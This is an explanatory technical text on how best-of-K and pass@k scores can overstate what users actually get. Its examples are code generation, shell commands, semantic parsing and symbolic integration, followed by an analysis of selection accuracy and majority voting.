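Most program failures (88.7%) were compilation errors, so Kulal and colleagues also used the compiler's messages to find the faulty line and try alternatives for it. *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (Yasunaga and Liang, 2020) lists the results with and without this addition. The last row of the table shows the share of programs with at least one correct candidate for every line, which is roughly the success rate an unlimited search could reach.

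| Method | New problems, B = 10 | New problems, B = 100 | New annotators, B = 10 | New annotators, B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable program only | 17.8% | 17.8% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| Search by probability | 26.5% | 32.5% | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Search that also locates errors | 28.4% | 34.2% | 44.4% | 53.7% |
| Unlimited search | 55.2% | 55.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

About nine-tenths of the gain at B = 100 came from trying more programs. The full method closed 44% of the gap to the unlimited search on new problems and 57% on new annotators, while the TOP reranker closed a quarter of the gap to its own ceiling. The two ceilings are not equivalent, but the difference is plausible because running a program gives much better evidence of whether it is correct than a score for how typical it looks.

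SPoC's rule is stricter than pass@k, which uses the same tests to choose a program and to score it. Suppose a system tries 100 programs, the 7th passes the public tests but fails a hidden one, and the 30th would pass every test. Under SPoC's rule, the system stops at the 7th program, submits it and fails, whereas pass@100 would count the problem as solved because the 30th program is correct.

SPoC's 44.7% is therefore a top-1 accuracy for the whole system, including the search and the public tests. A user who had such tests and could run 100 compilations would get that accuracy, while a user with only the pseudocode would get 24.6%.

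Renaming the metric can hide this distinction. In *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation*, Zhong, Stern and Klein (2020) improved the search by ruling out combinations that could not form a valid program, such as those that used an undeclared variable. They solved 55.1% of problems within 100 attempts and called this "top-100 accuracy". They counted a problem as solved if a program passed all the test cases, and did not separate public tests from hidden ones. On its own, "top-100 accuracy" suggests that a user would have to find the right program among 100.

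Their work also raised single-attempt success on the new-annotator test set from 30.7% to 46.0%. This 15-point gain, compared with 9 points at B = 100, would benefit even a user who had no tests. The top-100 figure alone does not show this improvement.

### Shell commands

For *NL2Bash*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2018) collected 9,305 pairs of English descriptions and commands for Bash, a language for controlling a computer by typing. A task often has many correct commands, and the answer key could not include them all, so three programmers judged each system's first three outputs by majority vote.

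The best system's first output was the correct complete command for 36% of the test descriptions, and at least one of its first three outputs was correct for 45%. Ignoring errors in arguments such as file names raised these figures to 49% and 61%.

In a preliminary comparison on 100 descriptions, which of two systems scored higher depended on K. Tellina, which fills in arguments using hand-written rules, got 29 complete commands right with its first output, while a neural model called CopyNet got 21. When any of three outputs could count as correct, CopyNet led 34 to 32. That two-command lead could easily be chance, but Tellina's eight-command lead at K = 1 had disappeared.

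The NLC2CMD competition set the same task in 2020. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021) explains that each system could return up to five commands, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A command scored up to 1 for using the right programs and options, and as low as −1 for using the wrong programs. The scorers ignored arguments and multiplied each score by that command's confidence. If any command scored above zero, the system received its highest score. Otherwise, it received its average score.

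Under this rule, confidence in a wrong command affects the score only when no command on the list is right. A system that returns four completely wrong commands followed by a perfect one, all with full confidence, scores 1.0, the same as a system that returns only the perfect command.

An earlier version of the rule always took the highest score, so a system could avoid a negative score by adding a last command with zero confidence, which scores 0. Averaging only partly fixed this. One wrong command with full confidence scores −1, but adding four commands with zero confidence raises the average to −0.2.

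Teams adapted their systems to the metric. Hubris found that the candidates in an ordinary beam were too similar, so it generated more candidates from two models, picked five that differed as much as possible, and gave them all full confidence. Another team searched the training data for similar descriptions and returned the commands attached to them. It raised its score from 0.404 to 0.413 by removing duplicates, and later from 0.429 to 0.472, mostly by lowering its confidence on difficult requests. Both changes could raise the score without improving the first command. The second gain, 0.043, was large given that the winning score was 0.532.

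Many text-to-SQL researchers score a query by running it and comparing the result with that of a reference query. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this kind of check overestimates accuracy, because a wrong program can give the right result by coincidence. For instance, a query that counts all customers gives the right number of French customers if every customer in the database is French. Best-of-K scoring makes the problem worse, since each extra candidate is another chance of a lucky match. Running the queries on several databases reduces the risk.

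### Acting on the first parse or showing a list

Exact match scores all wrong parses the same, but their consequences differ. In *Improving Semantic Parsing for Task Oriented Dialog*, the parser parsed "how many miles is the interstate backed up" as a question about the distance to the interstate. An assistant that executed this parse would give an irrelevant answer, and the user could ask again. Errors in the main intent, like this one, occurred 222 times. Wrong labels deeper in the tree occurred 850 times and can be harder to notice. An assistant that searches for events but misses the word "tomorrow" may return a believable list for the wrong day.

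A wrong shell command can do permanent damage, such as deleting a folder. Agarwal and colleagues report a suggestion to penalize wrong commands more heavily when they change the state of the machine. If a system executes its first output immediately, a correct command in second place does not prevent the damage, and best-of-K accuracy does not measure this risk.

Showing a list makes sense if nothing runs until the user has chosen, and if the user can recognise the right output faster than they could write it. The second condition often fails for beginners. For a request to copy a folder, the winning NLC2CMD system ranked a copy command first but omitted the option needed to copy folders. Someone who doesn't know Bash may not notice. As a remedy, Agarwal and colleagues discuss translating each command back into English so that users can see what it would do.

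The reranking figures for the plain RNNG can be used to decide how many parses to show users. Out of 100 requests, the correct parse came first for about 81, second for 9 and third to fifth for 3, and it was not in the top five for 7. Showing a second option would help nine users, and showing three more would help another three but give everyone else more to read. Any list would be a nuisance for the 81 users whose first parse was right. An assistant would therefore do better to ask only when it has reason to doubt its first choice, and to ask about the difference that matters, such as whether to change the current route or plan a new one.

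If users work through a list from the top, the score should reflect the correct answer's rank. Agarwal and colleagues mention mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the first candidate is correct, 1/2 if the second is, 1/3 if the third is, and so on. For the RNNG figures, this is about 0.86, between the top-1 accuracy of 0.81 and the best-of-5 accuracy of 0.93. Mean reciprocal rank still doesn't account for the harm a wrong command can do when a user tries it before reaching the right one.

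## Symbolic integration: a case where wide beams hid wrong first answers

A computer can often recognise a right answer in calculus, whereas an assistant often cannot tell which parse in a list is right. Integrating a function f means finding a function F whose derivative is f. Finding F can be very hard, but a program can easily check a proposed F by differentiating it and comparing the result with f. A well-known 2019 result used this kind of test to let every candidate in a beam count toward its accuracy. Later work on the same model found that its first candidate was often wrong, even on simple problems.

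### The claim

In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019), Lample and Charton trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to write out integrals and solutions of differential equations. A differential equation relates an unknown function y to its derivatives. A first-order equation involves only the first derivative, y′, and a second-order equation also involves the second, y″. The model handles these problems like translation, turning one string of symbols into another. In these strings, operators come before the things they apply to, so 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) becomes + 2 × 3 + 5 2, which needs no brackets.

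Lample and Charton produced tens of millions of solved problems for training. For integration they used three methods:

- **Forward:** generate a random function and have an algebra program integrate it, discarding the failures.
- **Backward:** generate a random function and differentiate it. The derivative is the problem and the original function is the answer.
- **By parts:** combine known integrals into new ones, using the rule for integrating a product.

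For differential equations, they also worked backwards from a solution. For example, they started from c₁eˣ + c₂e⁻ˣ and derived y″ − y = 0.

Exact match would reject many correct solutions. For the equation xy′ − y + x = 0, the reference solution is x log(c/x), where c is any constant. The model might write x log(c) − x log(x), which is the same function, or cx − x log(x), which describes the same family of solutions with a different constant. Lample and Charton therefore substituted each candidate into the equation, or differentiated it if the problem was an integral, and used the algebra program SymPy to check the result. Because checking was easy, they checked every candidate in the beam and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed. This is best-of-K accuracy with K equal to the beam width. The scores on 5,000 test problems were:

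| Problem type | b = 1 | b = 10 | b = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrals, forward | 93.6% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Integrals, backward | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Integrals, by parts | 96.8% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| First-order equations | 77.6% | 90.5% | 94.0% |
| Second-order equations | 43.0% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

A wider beam makes little difference for integrals, because greedy decoding already solves nearly all of them. For second-order equations, widening the beam from 1 to 50 removes two-thirds of the failures. The paper does not report the accuracy of the first candidate in the width-50 beam, so the 38-point gain could come partly from a better search and partly from the 49 extra candidates.

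Lample and Charton attribute the large gain on second-order equations to the number of equivalent solutions. For one first-order equation, all ten candidates in the beam were correct, each written differently. When a model splits its probability among many correct forms, a wrong answer can rank above all of them. For example, if five correct forms each have a probability of 0.12 and one wrong answer has 0.20, the wrong answer ranks first even though the correct forms total 0.60. Lample and Charton do not measure how often a wrong answer ranks first while correct ones have most of the probability.

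### The comparison with Mathematica

Lample and Charton also compared their model with commercial algebra software on 500 test problems of each type. They gave Mathematica, the strongest of the three programs, 30 seconds per problem.

| System | Integrals, backward | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | 84.0% | 77.2% | 61.6% |
| Model, b = 1 | 98.4% | 81.2% | 40.8% |
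| Model, b = 10 | 99.6% | 94.0% | 73.2% |
| Model, b = 50 | 99.6% | 97.0% | 81.0% |

On second-order equations, the model trails Mathematica by 21 points at beam width 1 but leads by 19 points at width 50. On first-order equations, it leads by 4 points at width 1, which Lample and Charton describe as on par, and by 20 points at width 50. On integrals, it leads at every width.

The 30-second limit does not explain the result for integrals. Raising the limit to three minutes increased Mathematica's score only from 84.0% to 84.6%, and solving every problem that still ran out of time would have brought the score to 86.2%. The paper does not give these figures for differential equations.

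The paper gives the scores at each beam width, but the company's announcement, Facebook AI's *Using neural networks to solve advanced mathematics equations* (2020), does not. It lists the model's accuracy as 99.7%, 94% and 81.2% on the three problem types, compared with 84%, 77.2% and 61.6% for Mathematica. It does not mention beam width or that up to 50 candidates were checked per problem, so a reader would naturally assume that the model gave one answer to each equation and that, on the third type, 81.2% of those answers were right.

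### Davis's review

Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called the work impressive but the claim to outperform Mathematica overstated. His main objection was that the test problems all came from the backward method, which produces long problems (about 70 symbols on average) with short answers (about 21). The results therefore showed that the model was very good at integrating long expressions with much shorter integrals, which Davis considers a niche that Mathematica's developers had little reason to prioritise.

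Lample and Charton's own results support this objection. A model trained only on backward problems solved 18.9% of forward problems at width 1 and 27.5% at width 50, so a wide beam made up for little of the missing training. Training on all three kinds of problem raised these scores to 89.1% and 94.3%.

Davis also argues that the comparison on differential equations was unfair to Mathematica. Mathematica can use special functions, such as Bessel functions, in its answers, so it searches a larger space of possible solutions. The model could only use elementary functions (powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions), and every test problem had a solution of that kind.

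Davis reports the scores for differential equations at widths 1 and 50 and calls them mixed, but he does not object to counting a problem as solved when any candidate is correct. His point that the model always gives an answer matters more for interpreting those scores. Most complicated functions have no elementary integral, and a small change to one of the test problems would almost certainly leave it without one. The model would still produce an answer, necessarily a wrong one, while Mathematica would presumably give up or run out of time. Davis writes that if a wrong answer is worse than none, Mathematica would win by an enormous margin on random complicated functions.

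The published scores could not show this difference, because every test problem had a solution and a wrong answer counted the same as no answer. A system that checked its candidates could decline to answer when none passed. Davis considers this remedy but points out that the check can be difficult. The function sin²(e^(eˣ)) + cos²(e^(eˣ)) always equals 1, so its integral is x. To confirm that, a program has to establish that the expression equals 1. No algorithm can settle every such question, although most are manageable in practice.

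### Wrong first answers on simple integrals

Welleck and colleagues tested the publicly released version of the model, which was trained on all three kinds of integral. They reported the results as Fail@k, which is one minus best-of-k accuracy.

One set of tests used simple functions with varied coefficients, with 1,000 pairs of numbers up to 100 drawn for each type of function. That range contained 99.4% of the positive whole numbers in a sample of the training data.

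| Function to integrate | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Fail@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁x | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| k₁ ln(k₂x) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| k₁x⁴² | 45.5% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| k₁ exp(k₂x) | 30.3% | 20.8% | 15.4% |
| k₁ sin(k₂x) | 29.7% | 19.6% | 6.6% |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 28.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| k₁ tan(k₂x) | 24.2% | 17.4% | 13.9% |

Most of these are textbook exercises. The integral of k₁ cos(k₂x) is (k₁/k₂) sin(k₂x). The model got 30 cos(39x) right, but for 17 cos(83x) its first answer was (1/17) sin(83x) instead of (17/83) sin(83x). It never failed on logarithms, where it only needed to copy the coefficients into the right places. Welleck and colleagues attribute the failures on the other functions to division, which the model had only partly learned. It reliably divided by 2 to integrate k₁x, but often failed to divide by 43 to integrate k₁x⁴².

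The failures extended beyond short textbook functions. The researchers also took validation problems that the model had solved and multiplied each by a whole number, which multiplies the correct answer by the same number. On these modified problems, the first answer was wrong 16.3% of the time, and all 50 candidates were wrong 5.4% of the time.

On the simple functions, checking more candidates hid most of the errors. With a beam of 500, the failure rate on k₁ exp(k₂x) was about 30% when only the first candidate counted and about 3% when any of the 500 could count. For the cosine function, only 0.1% of problems had no correct answer among the 500. Someone who saw only the best-of-500 score would think the model had almost mastered these integrals, although its first answer was wrong about a quarter of the time.

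### Model errors and search errors

A wrong first answer can have two causes. In a **search error**, the model gives a correct answer a higher probability than the one returned, but the beam discards it along the way. In a **model error**, the model gives the wrong answer the higher probability, so even a perfect search would return it. In Cho's three-letter example, the width-2 beam ranks (c, a, a) first. This is a search error if (a, a, a) is correct, because the model gives (a, a, a) a higher probability, and a model error if (c, b, c) is correct.

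A better search can fix a search error, but fixing a model error requires a better model or some other way to choose among the candidates.

Welleck and colleagues found mostly model errors. On the exponential functions, when all 500 candidates were wrong, the first candidate had an average probability of 0.94. The 500 candidates together had more than 99% of the probability, so any correct answer outside the list was very improbable under the model.

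When the list did contain a correct answer, the first candidate had an average probability of about 0.92. Welleck and colleagues describe the model as confidently incorrect in these cases, since the correct answer was often far down the list with a tiny probability. Their average appears to include problems where the first candidate was right, so the average for wrong first candidates alone may be lower, but it cannot be much below 0.70. About 72% of these problems had a correct first answer, and even if all of those answers had a probability of 1, the wrong ones would need to average 0.70 to bring the overall average to 0.92.

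The model's probabilities therefore don't reliably indicate which answers are wrong. A user who accepted every answer with a probability above 0.9 could still accept many wrong ones. Beam search finds some of the improbable right answers because, unlike random sampling, it must return 500 different candidates. An answer with a probability of 0.00001 would have only about a 0.5% chance of appearing in 500 random draws.

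The researchers also examined failures on forward problems, which resemble the training data. They compared the probability of the reference answer with the probabilities of the candidates in a width-10 beam. In 91.6% of cases where the first candidate was wrong, the reference answer was less probable than that candidate. In 65.2% of cases where all ten candidates were wrong, the reference answer was less probable than even the last one.

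Welleck and colleagues conclude that perfect search would not fix these failures. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because they are based on only one form of the correct answer, and a perfect search might find another form with a higher probability. Even if the percentages are accurate, search errors could explain about a third of the failures at k = 10.

### Sums and longer problems

The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a system that can integrate two functions separately should be able to integrate their sum. Welleck and colleagues took functions that the model integrated correctly and added them together to make 1,000 sums of two functions, 1,000 of three and 1,000 of four.

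| Functions added together | Number of terms | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Fail@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of x | 2 | 84.9% | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| | 3 | 99.5% | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| | 4 | 99.8% | 97.4% | 86.2% |
| Simple functions with coefficients | 2 | 29.2% | 16.2% | 8.6% |
| | 3 | 61.0% | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| | 4 | 60.0% | 38.7% | 23.1% |
| Validation problems | 2 | 15.0% | 14.5% | 6.8% |
| | 3 | 43.6% | 36.5% | 21.5% |
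| | 4 | 79.2% | 69.0% | 52.5% |

The model integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ correctly, for example, but its first answer for x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ was x²⁰⁵/205. A wider beam helped much less on sums of powers than on single functions. With 50 candidates checked, Welleck and colleagues report failure rates of 70.8% for sums of two terms and 86.2% for sums of four, although they also write that the rate on these sums did not fall below 90%. Across all 3,000 sums of powers, the failure rate fell from about 95% when only the first candidate was checked to 83% when 50 were.

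These figures may understate the failures because the researchers counted a candidate as correct if SymPy timed out while checking it, except on the validation problems at k = 50. These timeouts might also explain why sums of four powers appear easier than sums of three at k = 50, since longer expressions take longer to check.

Longer problems show the same limit. Expressions in the training data had up to 15 operators and functions, and the researchers generated the longer problems in the same way with a higher maximum. The last column shows how often the top ten included a correct answer when the first answer was wrong.

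| Operators and functions | Fail@1 | Fail@10 | Wrong first answers with a correct one in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 75% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 1.9% | 82% |
| 25 | 17.2% | 7.2% | 58% |
| 30 | 37.1% | 24.4% | 34% |
| 35 | 59.2% | 49.0% | 17% |

When the first answer was wrong, the beam usually contained a correct one for problems like those in training, but rarely for problems more than twice as long. A high best-of-K score on familiar problems therefore doesn't guarantee that checking more candidates will help on unfamiliar ones.

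Checking also takes time. For the 3,000 sums of powers, checking one candidate per problem took about 5 minutes in total, ten took 28 minutes and 50 took two and a quarter hours. These times assume that checking stops at the first success and that SymPy gives up on a candidate after one second. If all 50 checks per problem used their full second, the total would be almost 42 hours. Welleck and colleagues conclude that large numbers of candidates quickly become impractical to check. This is a real obstacle for a large evaluation but much less of one for someone with a single integral, because checking up to 50 candidates takes an average of 2.7 seconds per problem, well within the 30 seconds that Lample and Charton allowed Mathematica.

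### What a system with a checker may claim

A good reply to the complaint that users see only the first answer is that a program could generate 50 candidates, check each one, and return the first that passes. The wide-beam score would then be the top-1 accuracy of the whole program, just as SPoC's score included its search and public tests. On this reading, comparing 81.0% with Mathematica's 61.6% is legitimate, because each program returns one answer without using an answer key. The program could also decline to answer when every candidate failed, which would meet part of Davis's objection.

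The program can achieve this score only if its checker works, because a correct answer that the checker cannot confirm is of little use to someone who relies on the checker to choose. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (2026) notes that checking by differentiation is often easy, but is not always possible and depends on good simplification tools. Welleck and colleagues excluded hyperbolic functions from their tests because SymPy was poor at simplifying them.

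For differential equations, an incomplete solution can also pass the check. The function eˣ satisfies y″ − y = 0, so it passes the substitution test that Lample and Charton describe, but the general solution is c₁eˣ + c₂e⁻ˣ. A user who needs every solution would also have to check for the two constants. The paper does not report how often the model gave an incomplete solution.

This reply leaves three criticisms unanswered. First, the network and checker earned the wide-beam score together, but the announcement credited it to the network alone, although Lample and Charton acknowledge in their conclusion that the validity of a solution comes from an external program. Second, the score is weak evidence of whether the network has learned the rules of integration, which matters to anyone who wants to use a similar network where no check exists. Third, a checker can only select from the candidates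 it is given, so it could not help with the 83% of sums of powers for which all 50 candidates failed.

Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev (2024), in *AlphaIntegrator*, responded to these weaknesses by giving the algebra to a symbolic engine. Their network chooses the next step, such as a change of variable, and the engine carries it out, allowing only valid steps. The network no longer has to divide 17 by 83. They report a failure rate of 6.2% on k₁ exp(k₂x) with a beam of 5, compared with 20.8% for the older model with a beam of 10. For cosines the rates were 0.0% and 20.7%.

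The design probably accounts for much of this improvement, but the comparison is not exact. Ünsal and colleagues list coefficients from 1 to 50, while the figures for the older model match the earlier results for coefficients up to 100. The beams also differ, since a beam of 5 in AlphaIntegrator proposes five actions at each step of a longer search, whereas a beam of 10 in the older model produces ten complete answers.

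### Later results from beams

Wide beams do not always hide a weak first answer. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of fitting a formula to data. With a beam of 32, the model solved 6,125 of 10,000 problems. Most of the correct formulas were among the first three candidates, and almost none were below fifteenth place, so raising K from 15 to 32 would have added very little to the score.

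Polynomial decomposition is closer to the case of second-order equations. The task is to rewrite a polynomial as one polynomial applied to others, such as x⁴ + 2x² + 4 as h² + 3, with h = x² + 1. In *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO*, Lee, Huh and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to do this and counted a problem as solved if any of 30 candidates was correct. On two-variable polynomials, accuracy rose from 11% with greedy decoding to 69% with a beam of 30.

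They traced the gain to plus and minus signs. Their models predicted operators and numbers correctly about 90% of the time or more, but signs only about 52%, which is close to chance. Some of this uncertainty is inherent in the task, since h = −x² − 1 works just as well in the example above. But the signs in an answer must be consistent with each other, so one wrong sign can make the whole answer wrong.

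A beam suits this pattern of errors because changing a sign lowers an output's probability only slightly. Replacing a choice of probability 0.55 with one of probability 0.45 divides the output's probability by 1.2. Replacing a choice of probability 0.9 with one of probability 0.1 divides it by 9, about as much as 11 sign changes. The beam therefore keeps the high-probability structure and fills up with different combinations of signs.

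Five uncertain signs have 32 possible combinations, so a beam of 30 can cover nearly all of them. Lee and colleagues say that their answers typically contain fewer than ten signs and that a beam of about 30 covers most of the viable combinations. Nine independent signs would have 512 combinations, so that coverage claim can be true only if many answers have fewer signs or several combinations are correct.

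Much of the increase from 11% to 69% thus comes from trying signs that the model could not determine. Users can still get the higher accuracy, because a program can expand each candidate and compare the result with the original polynomial. This check is more reliable than the one for integrals, because two polynomials are equal exactly when their coefficients match.

Lee and colleagues then trained their models further, giving correct answers a larger reward the higher they ranked in the beam. Their smallest six-layer model had solved 26.1% of problems with a beam of 30. After this training it solved 26.0% with a beam of 16. A user would therefore have about half as many candidates to check for almost the same best-of-K score.

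*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports both greedy and beam results. The system solves an equation one step at a time, for example by subtracting b from both sides, and a beam of 5 keeps five sequences of steps. On 91 test equations, average accuracy was 0.73 with greedy decoding and 0.84 with the beam. Because the paper gives both numbers, readers can see that the network could solve most of the equations without the wider search.

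Those averages cover only the five of eight training runs that succeeded. The other three solved almost nothing at any beam width, so the averages over all eight would be roughly 0.46 and 0.53. In a separate set of five runs, which O'Keeffe uses for his main results, the scores were 0.67 and 0.79.

An equation counts as solved when the system finds one solution and confirms it by substitution, even if the equation has others. If the confirmation fails, the system reports no solution instead of a wrong one. A user who needs only one solution could therefore get the accuracy of either method, but the higher accuracy would require a longer search.

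## Checking whether anything can pick the right candidate

For symbolic integrals, a program can test 50 candidates and return one that passes, so a working system can achieve the accuracy measured with a wide beam. Most tasks have no such test, so whether users would get the best-of-K accuracy depends on how the system picks one answer from the K candidates.

### Delivered accuracy has two factors

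A system that returns one of its K candidates can be right only if at least one of them is correct and its selector then picks a correct one. This gives an identity:

delivered accuracy = best-of-K accuracy × selection accuracy

Delivered accuracy is the share of problems on which the user receives a correct answer. Selection accuracy is the chance that the selector picks a correct candidate when the list contains one. In the earlier example of 100 inputs, 85 lists contained a correct answer, and the system ranked it first in 60 of them. Selection accuracy was therefore 60/85, or about 71%. Multiplying this by the best-of-K accuracy of 85% gives the delivered accuracy of 60%.

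Selection accuracy can reverse a comparison between two systems. If system A has a best-of-10 accuracy of 90% and a selection accuracy of 50%, its final output is correct 45% of the time. If system B has a best-of-10 accuracy of 70% and a selection accuracy of 90%, its final output is correct 63% of the time. Oracle selection sets selection accuracy to 100% for both systems, which makes A look better.

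Choosing a candidate at random gives a selection accuracy of pass@1 divided by pass@k, so a selector is useful only if it beats that. As K grows, selection accuracy usually falls, because the newly solved problems tend to have one right candidate among many wrong ones. Extra samples raise delivered accuracy only if pass@k grows faster than selection accuracy falls.

### The model's own probability

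Chen and colleagues measured both factors on HumanEval in 2021. They drew 100 samples per problem from Codex-S, a version of Codex further fine-tuned on correct standalone functions.

| Program that counts | Problems solved | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single sample | 37.7% | 49% |
| The sample with the highest mean log-probability | 44.5% | 57% |
| Any sample that passes the scoring tests | 77.5% | 100% |

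Mean log-probability is the logarithm of each token's probability, averaged over all the tokens in a program. Choosing the candidate with the highest mean gained 6.8 points over a single sample, or 17% of the 39.8-point gap between a single sample and oracle selection. Choosing by the sum of the log-probabilities, which favours short programs, could do slightly worse than choosing at random.

Chen and colleagues described pass@k as selection by "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". They contrasted it with code completion in an editor, where there are no tests and the tool should show one suggestion to avoid overwhelming the user. They defended the score by arguing that drawing many samples and keeping one that passes roughly approximates how programmers try things, run them and fix them. This defence holds for a programmer who already has tests as good as the benchmark's, but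 one who has only a description of the function would get 44.5%.

### A few submissions instead of one

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) takes a middle course. AlphaCode is a DeepMind system for programming contests, where entrants may submit more than once but pay a penalty for failures. Its score, n@k, is the share of problems solved when the system draws k samples but may submit only n of them. The paper fixes n at 10 however many samples the system draws. AlphaCode chooses its ten submissions as follows:

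1. It runs every sample on the example tests printed in the problem statement and discards those that fail. This removes about 99% of them.
2. A second model writes new test inputs. AlphaCode groups the surviving programs by how they behave on these inputs, so that programs giving the same outputs share a cluster.
3. It submits one program from each cluster, from the largest to the smallest. If there are fewer than ten clusters, it goes round again with programs it has not yet submitted.

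Step 1 alone is not enough, because for many problems it can leave tens of thousands of programs. For about 10% of problems, no sample passes even the example tests.

The identity still holds for n@k if selection accuracy means the chance that at least one of the n submissions is correct. With n = 1, the score is delivered accuracy, and with n = k it is pass@k. 10@k therefore measures how often someone would succeed with ten guesses and a judge to check them. A contest provides that judge, but elsewhere a person would have to read up to ten programs and recognise the right one.

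### Why voting stops improving

Brown and colleagues compared tasks that have an automatic check with tasks that have none. SWE-bench Lite is a set of real GitHub issues (bug reports and requests) that a model has to resolve by editing the project's code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of them with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one attempt passed the scoring tests for 56% of the issues, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time.

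They also drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. These answers could only be checked against the answer key, so they tried three selectors: a majority vote on the final answer, a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The table shows the selector that gained most from the extra samples.

| Samples per problem | At least one correct | Selector's answer correct | Selection accuracy |
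|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% | 42% |

Drawing a hundred times as many samples raised best-of-K accuracy by more than 15 points, but it raised the accuracy of the selected answers by less than one point. All three selectors levelled off at about 100 samples according to the body of the paper, or at several hundred according to its abstract.

Bay and Yearick explain why the accuracy of majority voting levels off. In this literature, a majority vote returns the most common answer, even if that answer has less than half the votes. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it, so the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. The vote on a given problem therefore ends up always right or always wrong, depending on whether that answer is correct. Over a whole benchmark, accuracy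 approaches the share of problems whose most probable answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling, and drawing more samples cannot raise it.

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. The remaining 0.3 is spread over wrong answers that never repeat.

| Samples | At least one correct | Vote correct |
|---|---|---|
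| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 30% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 11% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | under 0.1% |

Voting helps at first because it eliminates the answers that never repeat. That leaves the right answer, with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer, with probability 0.4. With few samples, the right answer can still get more votes by luck. With more samples, luck matters less and the wrong answer wins almost every time, while best-of-K accuracy on the same samples approaches 100%.

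If the leading wrong answer had a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.4, the vote's accuracy would also approach 100%, although the model would still be wrong 70% of the time. Votes commonly succeed on problems that the model usually gets wrong. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each of 500 MATH problems. The vote was right on 45% of the problems, but the model had a success probability above one half on only 20%. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong, where its wrong answers were scattered.

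Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, calculate how much the scattering of wrong answers affects a vote. In their example, the model is right with probability 0.3, wrong with probability 0.6 and gives no valid answer with probability 0.1. A vote among 16 samples is right 7.4% of the time if the wrong answers are all the same, and 88.7% of the time if they are spread evenly over 32 different answers. Pass@1 is 30% and pass@16 is 99.7% in both cases, so neither score can be used to predict whether a vote would work.

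### How much of the gap selectors have closed

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives an early comparison of voting and pass@k for Minerva, Google's language model trained further on mathematical text. The 62-billion-parameter version solved 27.6% of MATH problems with one answer and 43.4% with a vote among 256 samples. At least one of the 256 samples was correct for 84.5% of the problems (pass@256). Voting was significantly more accurate than choosing by the model's own probability, and it reached 97% of its final accuracy by 64 samples.

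The table lists this alongside the Codex-S result and Bay and Yearick's measurements, which include GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Candidates were selected by mean log-probability for Codex-S and by vote for the other models.

| Model and problems | Samples | One answer | Selector's answer | At least one correct | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-S, HumanEval | 100 | 37.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 17% |
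| Minerva 62B, MATH | 256 | 27.6% | 43.4% | 84.5% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% | 43% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% | 57% |

Voting closes the most of the gap between top-1 and best-of-K accuracy where the model was already nearly always right. These models are old or small, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

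Li and Li (October 2026) tested newer but also small models, with up to about 4 billion parameters. They used runs of 16 samples on multiple-choice questions, word problems and a word-sorting task. The vote still picked a wrong answer in 2% to 46% of the runs that contained the right one, depending on the model and task, so selection accuracy ranged from 54% to 98%.

In 81–98% of these failures, the right answer first appeared early enough to win the vote if enough of the remaining samples had agreed with it. But drawing more samples does not necessarily make the vote more accurate. On MATH, Li and Li found that going from 16 to 1,024 samples of Llama-3-70B raised best-of-K accuracy from 80.0% to 95.2%, while the vote's accuracy stayed near 60%.

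Voting can become much more accurate when fewer samples agree on the same wrong answer. On the word-sorting task, Li and Li shuffled the input words differently for each sample. The vote's accuracy rose by 21.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, although single answers were about as accurate as before. They then discarded every answer that did not contain exactly the words in the input. On 384 new inputs, this raised the vote's accuracy from 74.2% to 92.2% and never turned a right result into a wrong one. The check cannot confirm that the words are in the right order, but it still removes wrong answers that could outvote the right one.

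Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, raised GPT-4o-mini's pass@100 on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, from 82% to 90% by varying its instructions. They also show that the benefit of such variety can vanish under majority voting. Varied samples can include a right answer that was missing before without making it the most common answer.

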